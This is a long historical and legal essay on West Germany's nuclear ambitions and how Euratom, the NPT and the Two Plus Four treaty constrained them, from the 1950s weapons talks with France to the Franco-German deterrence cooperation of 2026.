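Accurate accounting would not have stopped a government that decided to take the plutonium openly. Safeguards give the shortest warning once plutonium has been separated, because it then only has to be turned into metal and fitted into a weapon. West Germany did not take those steps. Kollert accepts that it never built a bomb or a core for one, but he lists government studies of underground nuclear explosions from the early 1960s and a 1968 report on how heavy metals behave at very high temperatures. Euratom's inspectors would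 not have seen such work, because calculations do not use nuclear material.

Centrifuges offered a route to a uranium bomb. They spin uranium gas very fast, which pushes the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 towards the wall. Each machine enriches the gas only a little, so a plant needs many connected in stages. Wilhelm Groth, a chemist at the University of Bonn who had worked on the method, sent three centrifuges to Brazil in 1953, although the United States intervened at the last minute. Degussa later developed the technology until July 1960, when the American government pressed Adenauer to stop the work.

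News of the centrifuge work also worried people in Britain. In November 1960 the Labour member Stephen Swingler asked in parliament about German research into "new and cheaper methods of producing atomic weapons". Edward Heath replied that he had seen no evidence of it and invited Swingler to send him any he had, according to Hansard (1960). Heath was right that a centrifuge is not a weapon, but Swingler had reason to worry, because the operators of a plant built for reactor fuel can make bomb-grade uranium by feeding the product through again or rearranging the connections between machines.

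During these years West Germany was still developing its centrifuges and had no industrial enrichment plant. Euratom could account for the uranium that went into and came out of the test machines, but its safeguards covered nuclear material, not the centrifuges themselves. A company could therefore design better machines, make thousands of parts and train engineers without handling any material that Euratom tracked. At a declared plant, regular sampling would have shown an unexpected level of enrichment. A hidden centrifuge plant would have been harder to find than one using the older diffusion method, in which gas passes through porous barriers, because centrifuges need much less electricity.

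### The weapons talks with France and Italy

Euratom membership did not prevent West Germany from negotiating a joint weapons programme with France and Italy. According to an article in IPS Journal, the French defence minister, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, pointed out that the 1954 ban applied only to German territory. The partners could therefore produce the weapons in France, where the defence exemption would also have kept Euratom's inspectors away. By November 1957 the three defence ministers had agreed that France and West Germany would each pay 45 percent and Italy 10 percent. They signed a further agreement in April 1958, three months after the Euratom Treaty took effect. The first known project was a plant to make highly enriched uranium. Kollert infers that the final aim was hydrogen bombs, which is plausible, but no surviving agreement states this. In May 1958 Strauss told a member of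 parliament that none of the three countries had presented a plan to develop atomic weapons together. Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power that year, ended the scheme by ignoring the agreement because he wanted a French bomb under French control.

The plan would have let West Germany contribute money and expertise without sending any plutonium of its own. There is no good evidence that France bought German plutonium for weapons in this period. The plutonium purchases that Euratom uncovered in 1968 came from Italy and Canada.

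### Did the government choose its reactors for the bomb?

Kollert thinks military motives dominated the early programme, and that from about 1960 the government settled for a civilian industry it could convert to weapons if circumstances changed. Hanel's *Die Bombe als Option* (2015) also treats the bomb as a motive for the programme and dates a change in its priorities to 1961–1963.

The historian Joachim Radkau, who published a study of the German nuclear industry in 1983, saw a contradictory mixture of scientific, political, economic and military interests. He did not rule out the bomb as a motive, noting that Strauss took a special interest in the MZFR and that a wish to keep weapons possible played some part at first. But he thought the project suffered mainly from the lack of a clear plan. *Halbwertszeiten*, an essay on nuclear power in West German history, similarly describes overlapping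 interests in electricity, industrial policy, research and defence. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much the military motive mattered. It is hard to settle, partly because many of the relevant records were still closed, as Radkau complained in *Aufstieg und Fall der deutschen Atomwirtschaft* (2013).

The choice of heavy water and natural uranium is a good test because there was a cheaper alternative, the American light-water reactor, which used ordinary water and enriched fuel. German electricity companies preferred it, but the government's advisers drew up the first reactor programme in 1956 and 1957 without consulting them. The advisers chose heavy water over graphite because they expected a neutron flux about fifty times higher, which would produce plutonium faster. They did not discuss the cost of replacing lost heavy water or of making the fuel last longer.

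In July 1957 the physicist Heinz Maier-Leibnitz asked the working group on reactors why West Germany needed so much plutonium. According to the minutes, he was told that plutonium was the only economical choice and that uranium-235 was impractical. Yet two months earlier an official in the atomic ministry had written that nobody knew whether reactors could reuse the plutonium they made.

West Germany may have had reasons other than weapons for choosing heavy-water reactors, although the choice looks suspicious. German scientists knew the design from the war, and chemical companies had already tried five ways of making heavy water. Many people expected uranium to become scarce. A high neutron flux is also useful for testing materials. Siemens later sold a heavy-water reactor to Argentina, so the design had some commercial value. A government that wanted only a bomb could have built graphite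 reactors, as Britain and France did.

Natural uranium gave West Germany independence from American fuel, and this would have helped an export industry as well as a weapons programme. In September 1957 Walther Schnurr, a senior official in the atomic ministry, asked whether West Germany should produce its own uranium to avoid the international controls that came with foreign supplies. Maier-Leibnitz objected that nobody had an interest in refusing controls that only checked for peaceful use. Domestic production would have avoided conditions set by a foreign seller, but from January 1958 Euratom had the right to inspect German uranium as well.

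The fate of the heavy-water reactors is evidence that military aims were not dominant throughout. In 1963 the ministry let electricity companies choose the reactor type, and they chose light water. The government still paid most of the cost of one more heavy-water station, at Niederaichbach in Bavaria, but its designers switched from natural to slightly enriched uranium to make it more economical. It ran on trial for only a year and a half and closed in 1974.

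Kollert replies that by then the government had moved on to reprocessing and breeder reactors, which would serve the same purpose better. That may be true, but he also argues that officials disguised their military aims in civilian language, even in internal files. If building heavy-water reactors, abandoning them, and the absence of military language all support the theory, it is hard to see what evidence could count against it.

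The better evidence for a military motive comes from letters and money. Erich Bagge, a physicist who had worked on the wartime project, admitted while interned in England in 1945 that he had wanted to build a bomb, according to Krieger. In February 1958 he sent Strauss, by then defence minister, a plan for a reactor that could deliver plutonium within two or three years using "purely German" means. He wrote that it did not matter whether anyone used the heat. That September he proposed presenting the reactor as a heating plant to avoid mentioning plutonium in public. The reactor working group chose the MZFR over Bagge's design in December 1959.

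Kollert also says that the defence ministry secretly paid for the MZFR, which planners expected to cost 100 million marks. His source is the recollection of a former colleague of Bagge's. A letter from Strauss in June 1961 lends the claim some support, since he agreed in it to keep paying for individual projects of special interest to defence. If true, this is the strongest known link between the defence ministry and a particular reactor. But the government had another reason to be secretive. A private note from 1960 describes the MZFR as a large reactor disguised as an experiment so that the federal government could pay for it without openly abandoning its policy of leaving power stations to private industry.

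Strauss would also have had trouble finding staff. In April 1957 eighteen leading nuclear scientists, fourteen of whom sat on the Atomic Commission's committees, declared publicly that they would not help to make, test or use atomic weapons. Strauss appointed Bagge and others to a new defence advisory council in March 1958, but its nuclear physics group had hardly met by 1961. In November 1961 the armed forces' planning staff considered making atomic weapons abroad or asking the WEU to lift the 1954 ban, but doubted that the other members would agree. The government was still interested in a bomb but had no working programme to build one.

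The evidence for deliberate latency is stronger than the evidence for a plan to build a bomb. Heinz Krekeler, who wrote the 1960 note, was the German member of the Euratom Commission, which was responsible for the inspectors. That September he drafted a letter to Adenauer saying that any country with a developed nuclear industry could easily put it to military use. He did not recommend doing so. He argued that West Germany would carry more political weight if it gave up atomic weapons by choice, and that it therefore needed a nuclear industry as good as those of other large industrial countries.

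Wolf Häfele, who ran the breeder project at Karlsruhe, was more specific in a paper of October 1966. He expected West German reactors to have produced about 1,000 kilograms of plutonium by 1975, enough for 125 bombs by the IAEA's measure. He wrote that the technological threshold for military use would become "extraordinarily small", and that crossing it in the 1970s would not noticeably strain the federal budget. Kollert reads the paper as a veiled case for keeping the option open, but admits he may have misread it. Häfele's stated argument was that the NPT must not restrict civilian plutonium work, and Euratom's rules already allowed everything he wanted to build.

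## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the dispute over who inspects, 1965–1977

In October 1956 Franz Josef Strauss told the West German cabinet that Euratom was more a sacrifice than an advantage. In 1967 he was back in the cabinet as finance minister, and his government was telling Washington that it could not accept a Non-Proliferation Treaty that damaged Euratom. Article III of the treaty would send IAEA inspectors into civilian nuclear plants in every treaty member without nuclear weapons, and West German ministers had come to prefer Euratom's inspectors, who were already in place.

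The United States presented its first draft of the treaty in August 1965 to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. West Germany had no seat there, and France left its seat empty. Italy was the only Euratom member taking part, as the American negotiator George Bunn points out in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006). The West Germans therefore had to bargain with the Americans, who then bargained with the Soviets.

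Under the 1965 draft, states would agree only to help apply "International Atomic Energy Agency or equivalent international safeguards". The word "equivalent" allowed for Euratom safeguards. The Soviet government regarded Euratom's work as self-inspection, the same complaint the IAEA's first head had made in 1958. Moscow wanted IAEA inspectors in every Euratom country except France, which it accepted as a nuclear-weapon state.

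### Why Bonn defended Euratom

Euratom inspected civilian plants in both France and West Germany, although French plants with military work got special treatment. Under the NPT, IAEA inspectors would go to West Germany but not to France. This threatened the bargain of the 1950s, when Bonn had accepted supervision partly because its neighbours accepted it too.

German officials also worried about industrial espionage. In March 1967 the foreign minister, Willy Brandt, and his disarmament ambassador, Swidbert Schnippenkoetter, raised the risk with William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Schnippenkoetter wanted the IAEA to follow only the flow of nuclear material. Some IAEA inspectors might be Soviet citizens, but Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, noted in a *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that IAEA rules already let a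 country refuse them. An American expert just back from Bonn thought the Germans would be satisfied if they had this in writing.

Foster said that two men needed only two days to inspect an American power reactor, and Vice President Hubert Humphrey thought the danger of espionage was exaggerated because most of the information was already public. These arguments were reasonable for reactors of American design, but less convincing for the centrifuges and fuel plants that German companies were developing themselves.

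The Germans and Italians also feared that Euratom would split. If the IAEA took over inspection in five member states, Euratom's inspectors would have only France left, and the French might see little reason to keep admitting them. A West German diplomat told the State Department in September 1967 that France could then free itself from all controls. The Italians expected nuclear investment to move to France, according to a declassified history of the negotiations that draws on the diplomatic cables (U.S. Department of State, 2018). The American official who heard this argument doubted it.

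Belgium and the Netherlands wanted the treaty and were ready to accept some inspection beyond Euratom's own, but they had narrower objections. They wanted a clear right for Euratom to negotiate with the IAEA, and the Belgians wanted to know whether American fuel would keep arriving if the negotiations failed. They also disliked a phrase that extended safeguards to whatever a state did "anywhere", because Euratom members shared facilities in France. The Soviets said they did not expect IAEA safeguards to cover the joint Franco-German facility at Grenoble.

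### The deadline and the drafts of 1967

Fisher proposed that Euratom's inspectors act like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA like the outside accountant who checks their work. The Americans put this idea into a draft they gave their allies on 31 March 1967. Under this draft, Euratom's safeguards would count under the NPT if the IAEA could verify them by procedures both organisations accepted.

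The draft also required Euratom and the IAEA to agree within three years of the treaty's entry into force. If they did not, "the safeguards of the IAEA shall be applied". Diplomats called this the guillotine clause. It put Euratom in a weak position, since the IAEA could get everything it wanted by letting the time run out. The Americans argued that without a deadline other countries would put off inspection until Euratom had settled its terms. West Germany proposed that an agreement "shall be reached" within three years, with no mention of what would happen otherwise. The Americans and the other Euratom governments accepted this wording in April.

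Some American officials doubted that Bonn was negotiating in good faith. On 8 April the State Department's intelligence staff concluded that West German policy might now be "to try to kill off the treaty project" without taking the blame. *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), an earlier volume of the State Department's history, shows that they had no direct evidence of such a decision. Nine days later the West German ambassador told Humphrey that Bonn's two main concerns had been "taken care of entirely" and that he had advised his government to support the treaty.

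Division within the government explains this better than a secret plan does. Kurt Georg Kiesinger, chancellor since December 1966, led a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats. Brandt, a Social Democrat, wanted a treaty, but Strauss threatened to resign if West Germany signed it. Kiesinger called the treaty the most difficult single problem in German-American relations.

In April, Hughes (1967) reported in *Intelligence Note from Thomas L. Hughes to the Acting Secretary* that the Soviets were still insisting that Article III name only the IAEA. The two superpowers left the article blank in the identical treaty drafts they presented in August.

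Bunn had got to know his Soviet counterparts on walks in the mountains near Geneva. One of them, Roland Timerbaev, suggested that states could accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states". This wording would let Euratom's members act together without naming Euratom in the treaty, which the Soviets refused to do. Neither delegation had permission to go this far. According to Bunn, the Americans therefore reported the resulting text to Washington as a Soviet draft, and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. It was probably the text that the Soviet ambassador, Alexei Roshchin, formally offered on 1 September, which the State Department's history calls a Soviet compromise.

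The West Germans found the compromise worse than the American draft. Their NATO ambassador, Wilhelm Grewe, objected that "together with other States" did not describe Euratom, a supranational body with powers of its own. Foster had already made a similar argument to the Soviets, based partly on Euratom's unusual form of ownership, which its own lawyers had struggled to explain. He told them that Euratom owned the fissile material and that even host-country officials could not enter four of its facilities without its consent. The IAEA would therefore have to deal with Euratom to inspect them.

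The French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told the American ambassador that Euratom could not act without France, and that France would take no part. A French official in Vienna contradicted him, saying that France would not object to an agreement with the IAEA once the treaty was signed.

Opponents of the treaty in Bonn used the French problem to argue against it. On 12 October the science minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, and Karl Carstens, now state secretary for defence, reportedly advised Kiesinger to sink the treaty because France could escape safeguards if Euratom broke up. Carstens had helped to draft the compromise on Euratom in November 1956. Brandt persuaded the chancellor to take a milder line, but wrote to the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, the next day that West Germany would not accept "double controls". He added that he was astonished at the insinuations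 against his government for honouring the Euratom treaty.

Later that month the five members without nuclear weapons agreed on common terms:

- Safeguards must apply to nuclear material, not to plants.
- In Euratom countries they must rest on an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA.
- That agreement must be based on the IAEA verifying Euratom's safeguards.
- Supplies of nuclear material to Euratom must continue until the two organisations agree.
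- No deadline or other provision may weaken Euratom's position in the talks.

The Americans gave the Soviets a new text on 2 November. It replaced the requirement that states accept "IAEA safeguards" with one that they negotiate the terms of their safeguards with the IAEA, within the limits of its statute and safeguards system. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, accused the Euratom countries of blackmail and dismissed their inspections as verification "en famille". The Soviets held out until January 1968, when they accepted the text in return for a public American statement that any agreement must enable the IAEA to give assurance that nobody was diverting material.

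Article III covers all source material and special fissile material in the peaceful nuclear activities of states without nuclear weapons. These states may conclude their agreements with the IAEA individually or together. They must start negotiating within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, or by the date they ratify if that is later, and the agreement must take effect within another 18 months. The article does not provide for the IAEA to take over if they miss the deadline.

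The Americans also tried to make the treaty look less unequal. On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later. Brandt called Johnson's offer a significant step towards equality. The American offer took effect only in December 1980, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*.

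### Signature in 1969 and ratification in 1975

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968. The Euratom countries could sign it and then refuse to ratify until they had satisfactory terms from the IAEA, because the deadlines in Article III bind only states that have ratified. The Americans had pointed this out to their allies in 1967.

Waiting carried a risk because Article III also forbids parties to supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless the required safeguards apply to it. If the treaty took effect while Euratom was still negotiating, the United States might have to stop its deliveries. Britain promised to keep supplying fuel as long as the recipients negotiated in good faith. The Americans avoided a firm answer and called failure of the talks a "largely theoretical possibility".

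Kiesinger's government never signed. Brandt became chancellor in October 1969, and West Germany signed on 28 November. In a declaration made at the same time, his government said that it would ratify only after Euratom and the IAEA had reached an agreement compatible with the Euratom Treaty. It also stated its understanding that:

- NATO would continue to protect West Germany
- the treaty would not hinder European unification or civilian nuclear work
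- signing did not mean recognising East Germany

These conditions reflected the debate in Bonn. The Christian Democrats had feared that the treaty might outlast NATO, and one of their leading parliamentarians had asked Rusk about a formal right to withdraw if NATO dissolved. Rusk suggested a parliamentary resolution instead.

In 1970 and 1971 the IAEA drew up a standard agreement for states joining the NPT. The agreement uses a state's own accounts of its nuclear material and limits routine inspections to agreed points through which the material passes, which is close to what Schnippenkoetter had asked for in 1967. Bunn thinks the Euratom countries had enough leverage to protect their position because they had not yet ratified the treaty. He recalls that all five signed it in July 1968, but West Germany did not sign then.

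Talks between Euratom and the IAEA began in November 1971 and produced a text in July 1972, after seven rounds. The parties signed it in Brussels on 5 April 1973, along with Denmark and Ireland, which had just joined the European Communities. The IAEA reported that the agreement would bring more than half of the nuclear power plants in states without nuclear weapons under NPT safeguards. In its bill to the Bundestag, the government called it the *Verifikationsabkommen*, or verification agreement.

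West Germany ratified the NPT on 2 May 1975, together with Italy and the Benelux countries. The agreement with the IAEA came into force on 21 February 1977, almost seven years after the NPT did. In the meantime, Euratom's inspectors kept working in West Germany, but the IAEA did not verify their findings.

### How the IAEA checks Euratom's findings

The 1973 agreement, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/193 under the title *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany* and others (1973), sets out who does what. At a plant such as the one that separated plutonium at Karlsruhe, it works as follows:

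1. The operator describes the plant to the European Commission, which had taken over from the separate Euratom Commission in 1967. The Commission passes the description to the IAEA. They examine it together, and the IAEA can check it on site.
2. The two organisations agree how to divide the plant into areas for accounting, where to measure the material and how much inspection it needs. The European Commission (1979) refers to a set of "Rules and Methods" for calculating this effort.
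3. The operator reports receipts, shipments and stocks to the Commission. The Commission sends accounting reports to the IAEA.
4. Euratom's inspectors visit the plant, and on some visits IAEA inspectors come at the same time. Where possible, the IAEA inspectors do their work by watching Euratom's. They can make their own checks where the two sides have agreed on this in advance, or where an unforeseen problem makes it essential and urgent.
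5. The IAEA compares the results with the reports and calculates how much material is unaccounted for in each area, with a margin of error.
6. If the IAEA cannot verify that nobody has diverted material, its board can report this to the UN Security Council.

An operator might report 50 kilograms of plutonium in a tank, and Euratom's measurement might agree. If an IAEA sample then showed 52 kilograms, either someone had measured badly or the plant held 2 kilograms missing from its records. Without its own samples, the IAEA would have to rely on Euratom's measurement.

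The Germans had hoped to avoid this kind of check. When they sent the Americans their comments in November 1967, Fisher concluded that by "verification" they meant no IAEA inspectors in the Euratom countries at all. He told Rusk that the United States could not defend this, since it would rule out inspection for other arms control agreements too. The 1973 agreement requires the IAEA to make independent measurements and observations. In return, the IAEA must take account of how well Euratom's own system works and get the consent of the Community and the host country for each inspector it appoints, which settled the question of Soviet inspectors.

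### What remained different for France

France was not a party to the 1973 agreement and did not join the NPT until 1992. Euratom continued to inspect France's civilian plants but not its weapons work, which remained covered by the defence exemption. In 1978 France signed its own agreement with Euratom and the IAEA, under which it chose the material that the IAEA could inspect. West Germany, by contrast, had to submit all the material in its peaceful nuclear activities.

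The defence exemption remained in the Euratom Treaty after the NPT. West Germany could no longer use it for a bomb, but could still have used it for a nuclear submarine. The Americans had confirmed to the Italians in 1967 that the NPT does not forbid nuclear propulsion for warships, and the 1973 agreement contains a procedure for taking nuclear material for this purpose out of IAEA safeguards.

German plutonium could also still go to France. The Commission has to notify the IAEA of such transfers, but the IAEA's responsibility under the agreement ends once the receiving country takes charge of the material. The NPT does not bar a state without nuclear weapons from selling plutonium to a state that has them, but West Germany could not receive a weapon, or a share in controlling one, in return.

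### Did Euratom delay German accession or make it possible?

Gromyko saw Euratom as a shield against honest inspection, with some reason. Ministers who disliked the NPT for other reasons found it convenient to oppose the treaty in Euratom's name. Defending European integration might win Italian and Belgian support, whereas openly seeking to keep the nuclear option would have alarmed every neighbour. Carstens and Stoltenberg cited the danger to Euratom when they advised Kiesinger to sink the treaty altogether. The dispute also helped to delay IAEA inspection in West Germany until 1977, and even then Euratom's inspectors carried out much of it.

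The other reading is that West Germany would not have joined the NPT without Euratom. The American ambassador in Bonn reported in April 1968 that there was no clear majority in parliament for or against the treaty. The Social Democrats supported it, the Bavarian Christian Social Union opposed it, and the Christian Democrats were undecided, worried about European unification and Soviet interference in West German affairs. Keeping Euratom's inspectors and having the IAEA check their results partly addressed both concerns. It also gave Brandt something to show for his support of the treaty.

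Dutch conduct supports this second reading. The Dutch wanted the NPT, and in early 1968 they held up the Commission's first contacts with the IAEA, apparently because they feared it would adopt the German preference for checking only papers. Yet they agreed to the same five principles as Bonn and told the UN General Assembly in May 1968 that the IAEA should verify Euratom's safeguards. Protecting Euratom was therefore more than a German pretext. The IAEA also needed the help, and Fisher expected it to rely heavily on Euratom in practice because the NPT would greatly increase its workload.

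Euratom's role in the dispute probably changed over time. In 1967 it was the most respectable argument available to the treaty's opponents in Bonn. After Brandt became chancellor, the government wanted to join the treaty, and the argument over Euratom was about the terms of inspection.

### What the NPT added

Euratom never asked its members to give up nuclear weapons, and West Germany's 1954 renunciation covered only manufacture on its own territory. Under Article II of the NPT, a state without nuclear weapons promises not to make or otherwise acquire them, not to receive them or control over them "from any transferor whatsoever", and not to seek or accept help in making them. West Germany could therefore no longer lawfully take part in a joint bomb programme on French soil, as it had planned to do in 1957 and 1958, or buy a finished weapon from an ally.

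The promise had limits. The Americans interpreted "transfer" as giving up custody or ownership, so they could keep their own nuclear weapons in West Germany for NATO to use. They also told their allies that a future federal European state could inherit the nuclear status of France or Britain if it controlled its own defence and foreign policy. Fisher expected the Soviets to stay silent about this at best.

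West Germany had made its 1954 promise to its western allies, which would probably be understanding if it wanted changes. It now owed a wider promise to the Soviet Union as well. The Soviets had sought one directly in talks with Bonn about renouncing the use of force, proposing that West Germany give up making or acquiring nuclear weapons and any "direct or indirect access" to them. They offered to drop the demand if it joined the NPT. In the spring of 1968 the U.S. Department of State learned that Bonn considered this too dangerous, because the Soviets might use their own interpretation of the treaty to put pressure on NATO's defences and on German civilian nuclear work.

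Many German conservatives objected to the treaty for this reason. Adenauer attacked it in Madrid in February 1967, in his last major speech. Alois Mertes, a diplomat and later a Christian Democratic politician, thought it would freeze West Germany in an inferior position and leave it open to Soviet blackmail as American protection weakened. According to Krieger, Mertes also believed that European integration could advance only if it included security policy, and that the NPT would block this.

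The NPT was nevertheless easier to leave than Euratom. A member can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and the treaty was initially to last only 25 years. The Euratom Treaty had no withdrawal clause. If West Germany had left the NPT, Euratom's inspectors would still have had the right to enter its civilian plants, and the 1954 renunciation would still have applied.

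## The German renunciation from 1990 to 2026

When the two German states prepared to unite in 1990, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France still held rights over Berlin and over Germany as a whole from their victory in 1945. They gave up these rights in the Two Plus Four treaty, named for the two German states and the four powers that negotiated it. As part of the settlement, the Germans again renounced nuclear weapons.

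In Article 3 of the *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1991), the East and West German governments reaffirm that they will not make, possess or control nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. They add that a united Germany will also be bound by this commitment and by the NPT. The 1954 renunciation had covered only manufacture on West German territory.

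The German parliament's research service has described Article 3 in two ways. In *Rechtliche Grenzen einer etwaigen atomaren Bewaffnung Deutschlands* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages 2022), it wrote that Germany had given up possession in a binding treaty. In *Atomare Bewaffnung Deutschlands und Zwei-plus-Vier-Vertrag* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages 2024), it called the clause purely declaratory, reasoning that the NPT would have applied to the enlarged country anyway, since a treaty normally covers whatever territory a state has at the time.

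If Germany left the NPT, little of Article 3 would remain if the article only repeats older duties, but Germany would still be bound if it is a promise in its own right. The wording suggests the latter, because it mentions the NPT only as an example, after the words "in particular". Article 3 also covers possession of chemical weapons, which no general treaty banned until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, so it does more than list existing treaty duties.

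The Two Plus Four Treaty has no withdrawal clause, and the research service found no workable way out. Germany could not cite a breach by the four powers, because they have almost no obligations left under the treaty. It also could not use Adenauer's argument about changed circumstances. In the service's view, new alliances or a change of attitude between the parties would not be enough, and the doctrine does not apply to a treaty that fixes a border, as this one does. A revision would need the consent of every party, including Russia.

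The NPT, which its members made permanent in 1995, is formally easier to leave. Only North Korea has tried, in 2003, and other governments never accepted its withdrawal. The research service doubts that any German government could win enough support for a withdrawal, at home or abroad.

### Who inspects German plants now

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared plants. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives its inspectors wider powers. Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons signed their version in 1998, and it took effect in 2004. Governments must now also report nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. IAEA inspectors can visit places with no declared nuclear material, usually at a day's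 notice, and take samples to look for traces of it.

This narrows the gap that left much German centrifuge work unwatched in the 1960s. But the IAEA holds the new powers, and Euratom's own inspectors still track nuclear material.

The Commission revised its inspection rules most recently in *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (European Commission 2025), dated 26 May 2025. The regulation came into force on 6 July and replaced one from 2005. The European Commission (2025) lists the main changes:

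- lighter duties for users of small amounts of material
- attention to safeguards when companies design, rebuild or dismantle certain complex plants
- standard forms for deep waste repositories, for plants that pack spent fuel for burial and for new types of reactor
- more electronic reporting

Operators have time to adapt. According to VATESI, the Lithuanian nuclear regulator, many of the old annexes apply until 16 October 2028.

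The basic method has not changed since 1959. The Commission now describes its duty under Article 77 as covering "civil nuclear materials". The word "civil" is not in the article, but it fits the Court of Justice's 2005 ruling on military uses.

Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 and has no working reprocessing plant, so its plutonium is mostly locked in spent fuel. The new forms for repositories and packing plants will therefore matter more there than rules for running reactors. Two sites handle more sensitive material:

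- **Gronau**, near the Dutch border, has a centrifuge plant that enriches uranium for power reactors. It belongs to Urenco, a company with British, Dutch and German owners.
- **Garching**, near Munich, has a research reactor called FRM II, designed to run on uranium enriched to about 93 percent. Each fuel element contains about 8 kilograms of uranium. The IAEA's threshold for a bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so it would take at least four fresh elements to reach it.

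Euratom and the IAEA inspect these sites under the 1973 agreement. Gronau matters more for a possible bomb because it could keep producing material, while the Munich reactor only uses what others supply. Gronau can supply fuel for more than twenty large reactors. Making reactor fuel takes most of the enrichment work needed for bomb-grade uranium, so the plant's operators could produce material for a bomb quickly if they rearranged the centrifuges. Inspectors and Urenco's British and Dutch owners would probably notice. The Treaty of Almelo, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed in 1970, forbids using the joint technology to help a state without nuclear weapons acquire them.

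Henke, in *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma*, estimates that Germany could field a small arsenal in three to five years if it repurposed its enrichment plants and adapted existing aircraft or missiles. The estimate assumes full political commitment, and she finds no such commitment in Germany. She cites a poll in which 64 percent of Germans opposed building a bomb and 31 percent favoured it.

### French aircraft at Nörvenich

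Henke quotes Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, as saying that Germany "cannot and should not have its own nuclear weapons" because of its treaty commitments and international law. Merz looked instead to France and Britain to supplement American protection. In January 2026 he told the German parliament that his government was discussing "a joint nuclear umbrella with European allies", according to Arms Control Today's *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*.

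On 2 March the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced that France would build more warheads and stop publishing how many it had. He also offered European allies a part in what he called "dissuasion avancée", or forward deterrence. The same day he and Merz set up a nuclear steering group. Their statement, *Joint declaration of President Macron and Chancellor Merz* (Bundesregierung 2026), provides for talks on doctrine, visits to strategic sites and the participation of German conventional forces in French nuclear exercises. Both governments promised to keep to the NPT.

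American policy on such plans had shifted before. Henke describes Eisenhower as fairly permissive about nuclear cooperation between France, Italy and West Germany, whereas Kennedy opposed any West German nuclear build-up. Höller (2026), in *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans*, inferred from a senior Pentagon official's comments that Washington tacitly backed the Franco-German plan.

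Members of the German parliament have learned little about the steering group. When the AfD, a right-wing opposition party, asked how the group would work, the government declined to give details and said it expected the work to be classified as at least secret. In *Deutsch-französische Zusammenarbeit im Bereich der nuklearen Abschreckung und die geplante Nukleare Steuerungsgruppe* (Bundesregierung 2026), it explains that it would not describe Germany's part in a French exercise even in a classified answer. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the promise to respect the NPT. Euratom and the IAEA can't help much, because they inspect nuclear material, not consultations between governments.

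The first flights took place in July. Two nuclear-capable French Rafales and two German Eurofighters refuelled together in the air on their way to Nörvenich, an air base near Cologne, according to a defence ministry press release, *Deutsch-Französischer Verteidigungs- und Sicherheitsrat stärkt strategische Zusammenarbeit von Deutschland und Frankreich* (BMVg 2026). The Franco-German Defence and Security Council met at the base on 17 July. Its communiqué, *Conclusion of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council* (Bundesregierung 2026), calls the deployment of the Rafales "the first operational step" in the two countries' strategic cooperation. Neither document mentions nuclear weapons on board the aircraft.

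Merz confirmed that day that German conventional forces would join a French nuclear exercise before the end of the year. An Associated Press report, *France and Germany reach nuclear deal as Europe builds up defences* (South China Morning Post 2026), adds that Germany's participation would be conventional "for now". Merz also said that earlier German leaders had refused French offers of nuclear cooperation. Some had, but West Germany signed up to a joint programme with France in 1957, which de Gaulle later ended.

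France's 2026 offer is much narrower than its 1957 offer. Höller (2026), in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe*, reports that nine countries have joined the French scheme, and that France keeps ownership of the weapons and every decision about their use. Allies may take on conventional tasks and let French aircraft operate from their bases. Germany would get consultation and a supporting role, but no share in production.

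Politico identified the planned exercise as Poker, which rehearses a French nuclear air raid. France held it in late September with Rafales, tankers and radar aircraft, according to *Άσκηση POKER* (Σταύρου, 2026). It is unclear whether German forces took part. A conventional role can involve escorting the strike aircraft, as British Typhoon fighters did on 20 October when they accompanied Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike in an exercise called Rummy, according to *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time* (Ruitenberg, 2026).

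The NPT does not forbid Germany from escorting or refuelling a French bomber, because doing so does not give Germany a nuclear weapon or control over one. The council also discussed long-range missiles, and France, Germany and Britain are considering conventional ones with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Neither the NPT nor Article 3 stops Germany from building a missile that could one day carry a nuclear warhead.

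### Four options and the law

German participation could go further than exercises. The table compares four possibilities with the three treaties that matter most.

| Option | NPT | Two Plus Four Treaty | Euratom Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A German bomb | Breach | Breach | Breach as long as the 1973 agreement applies |
| German money for French weapons | No breach if Germany gets no weapon or control | No breach on the same condition | No breach |
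| French weapons on German bases | No breach if France keeps control | Breach only in the former East Germany and Berlin | No breach |
| A joint European force | Breach if Germany shares control | Breach if Germany shares control | No breach |

Euratom is a legal barrier to a German bomb mainly because of the NPT. The Euratom Treaty allows a declared military use, but Article 77 also requires the Commission to enforce the Community's safeguards commitments to the IAEA. In the 1973 NPT safeguards agreement with the IAEA, the Community promised to help ensure that German material was not diverted to nuclear weapons. The Supply Agency could also refuse to supply a bomb programme because the programme's purpose would be unlawful.

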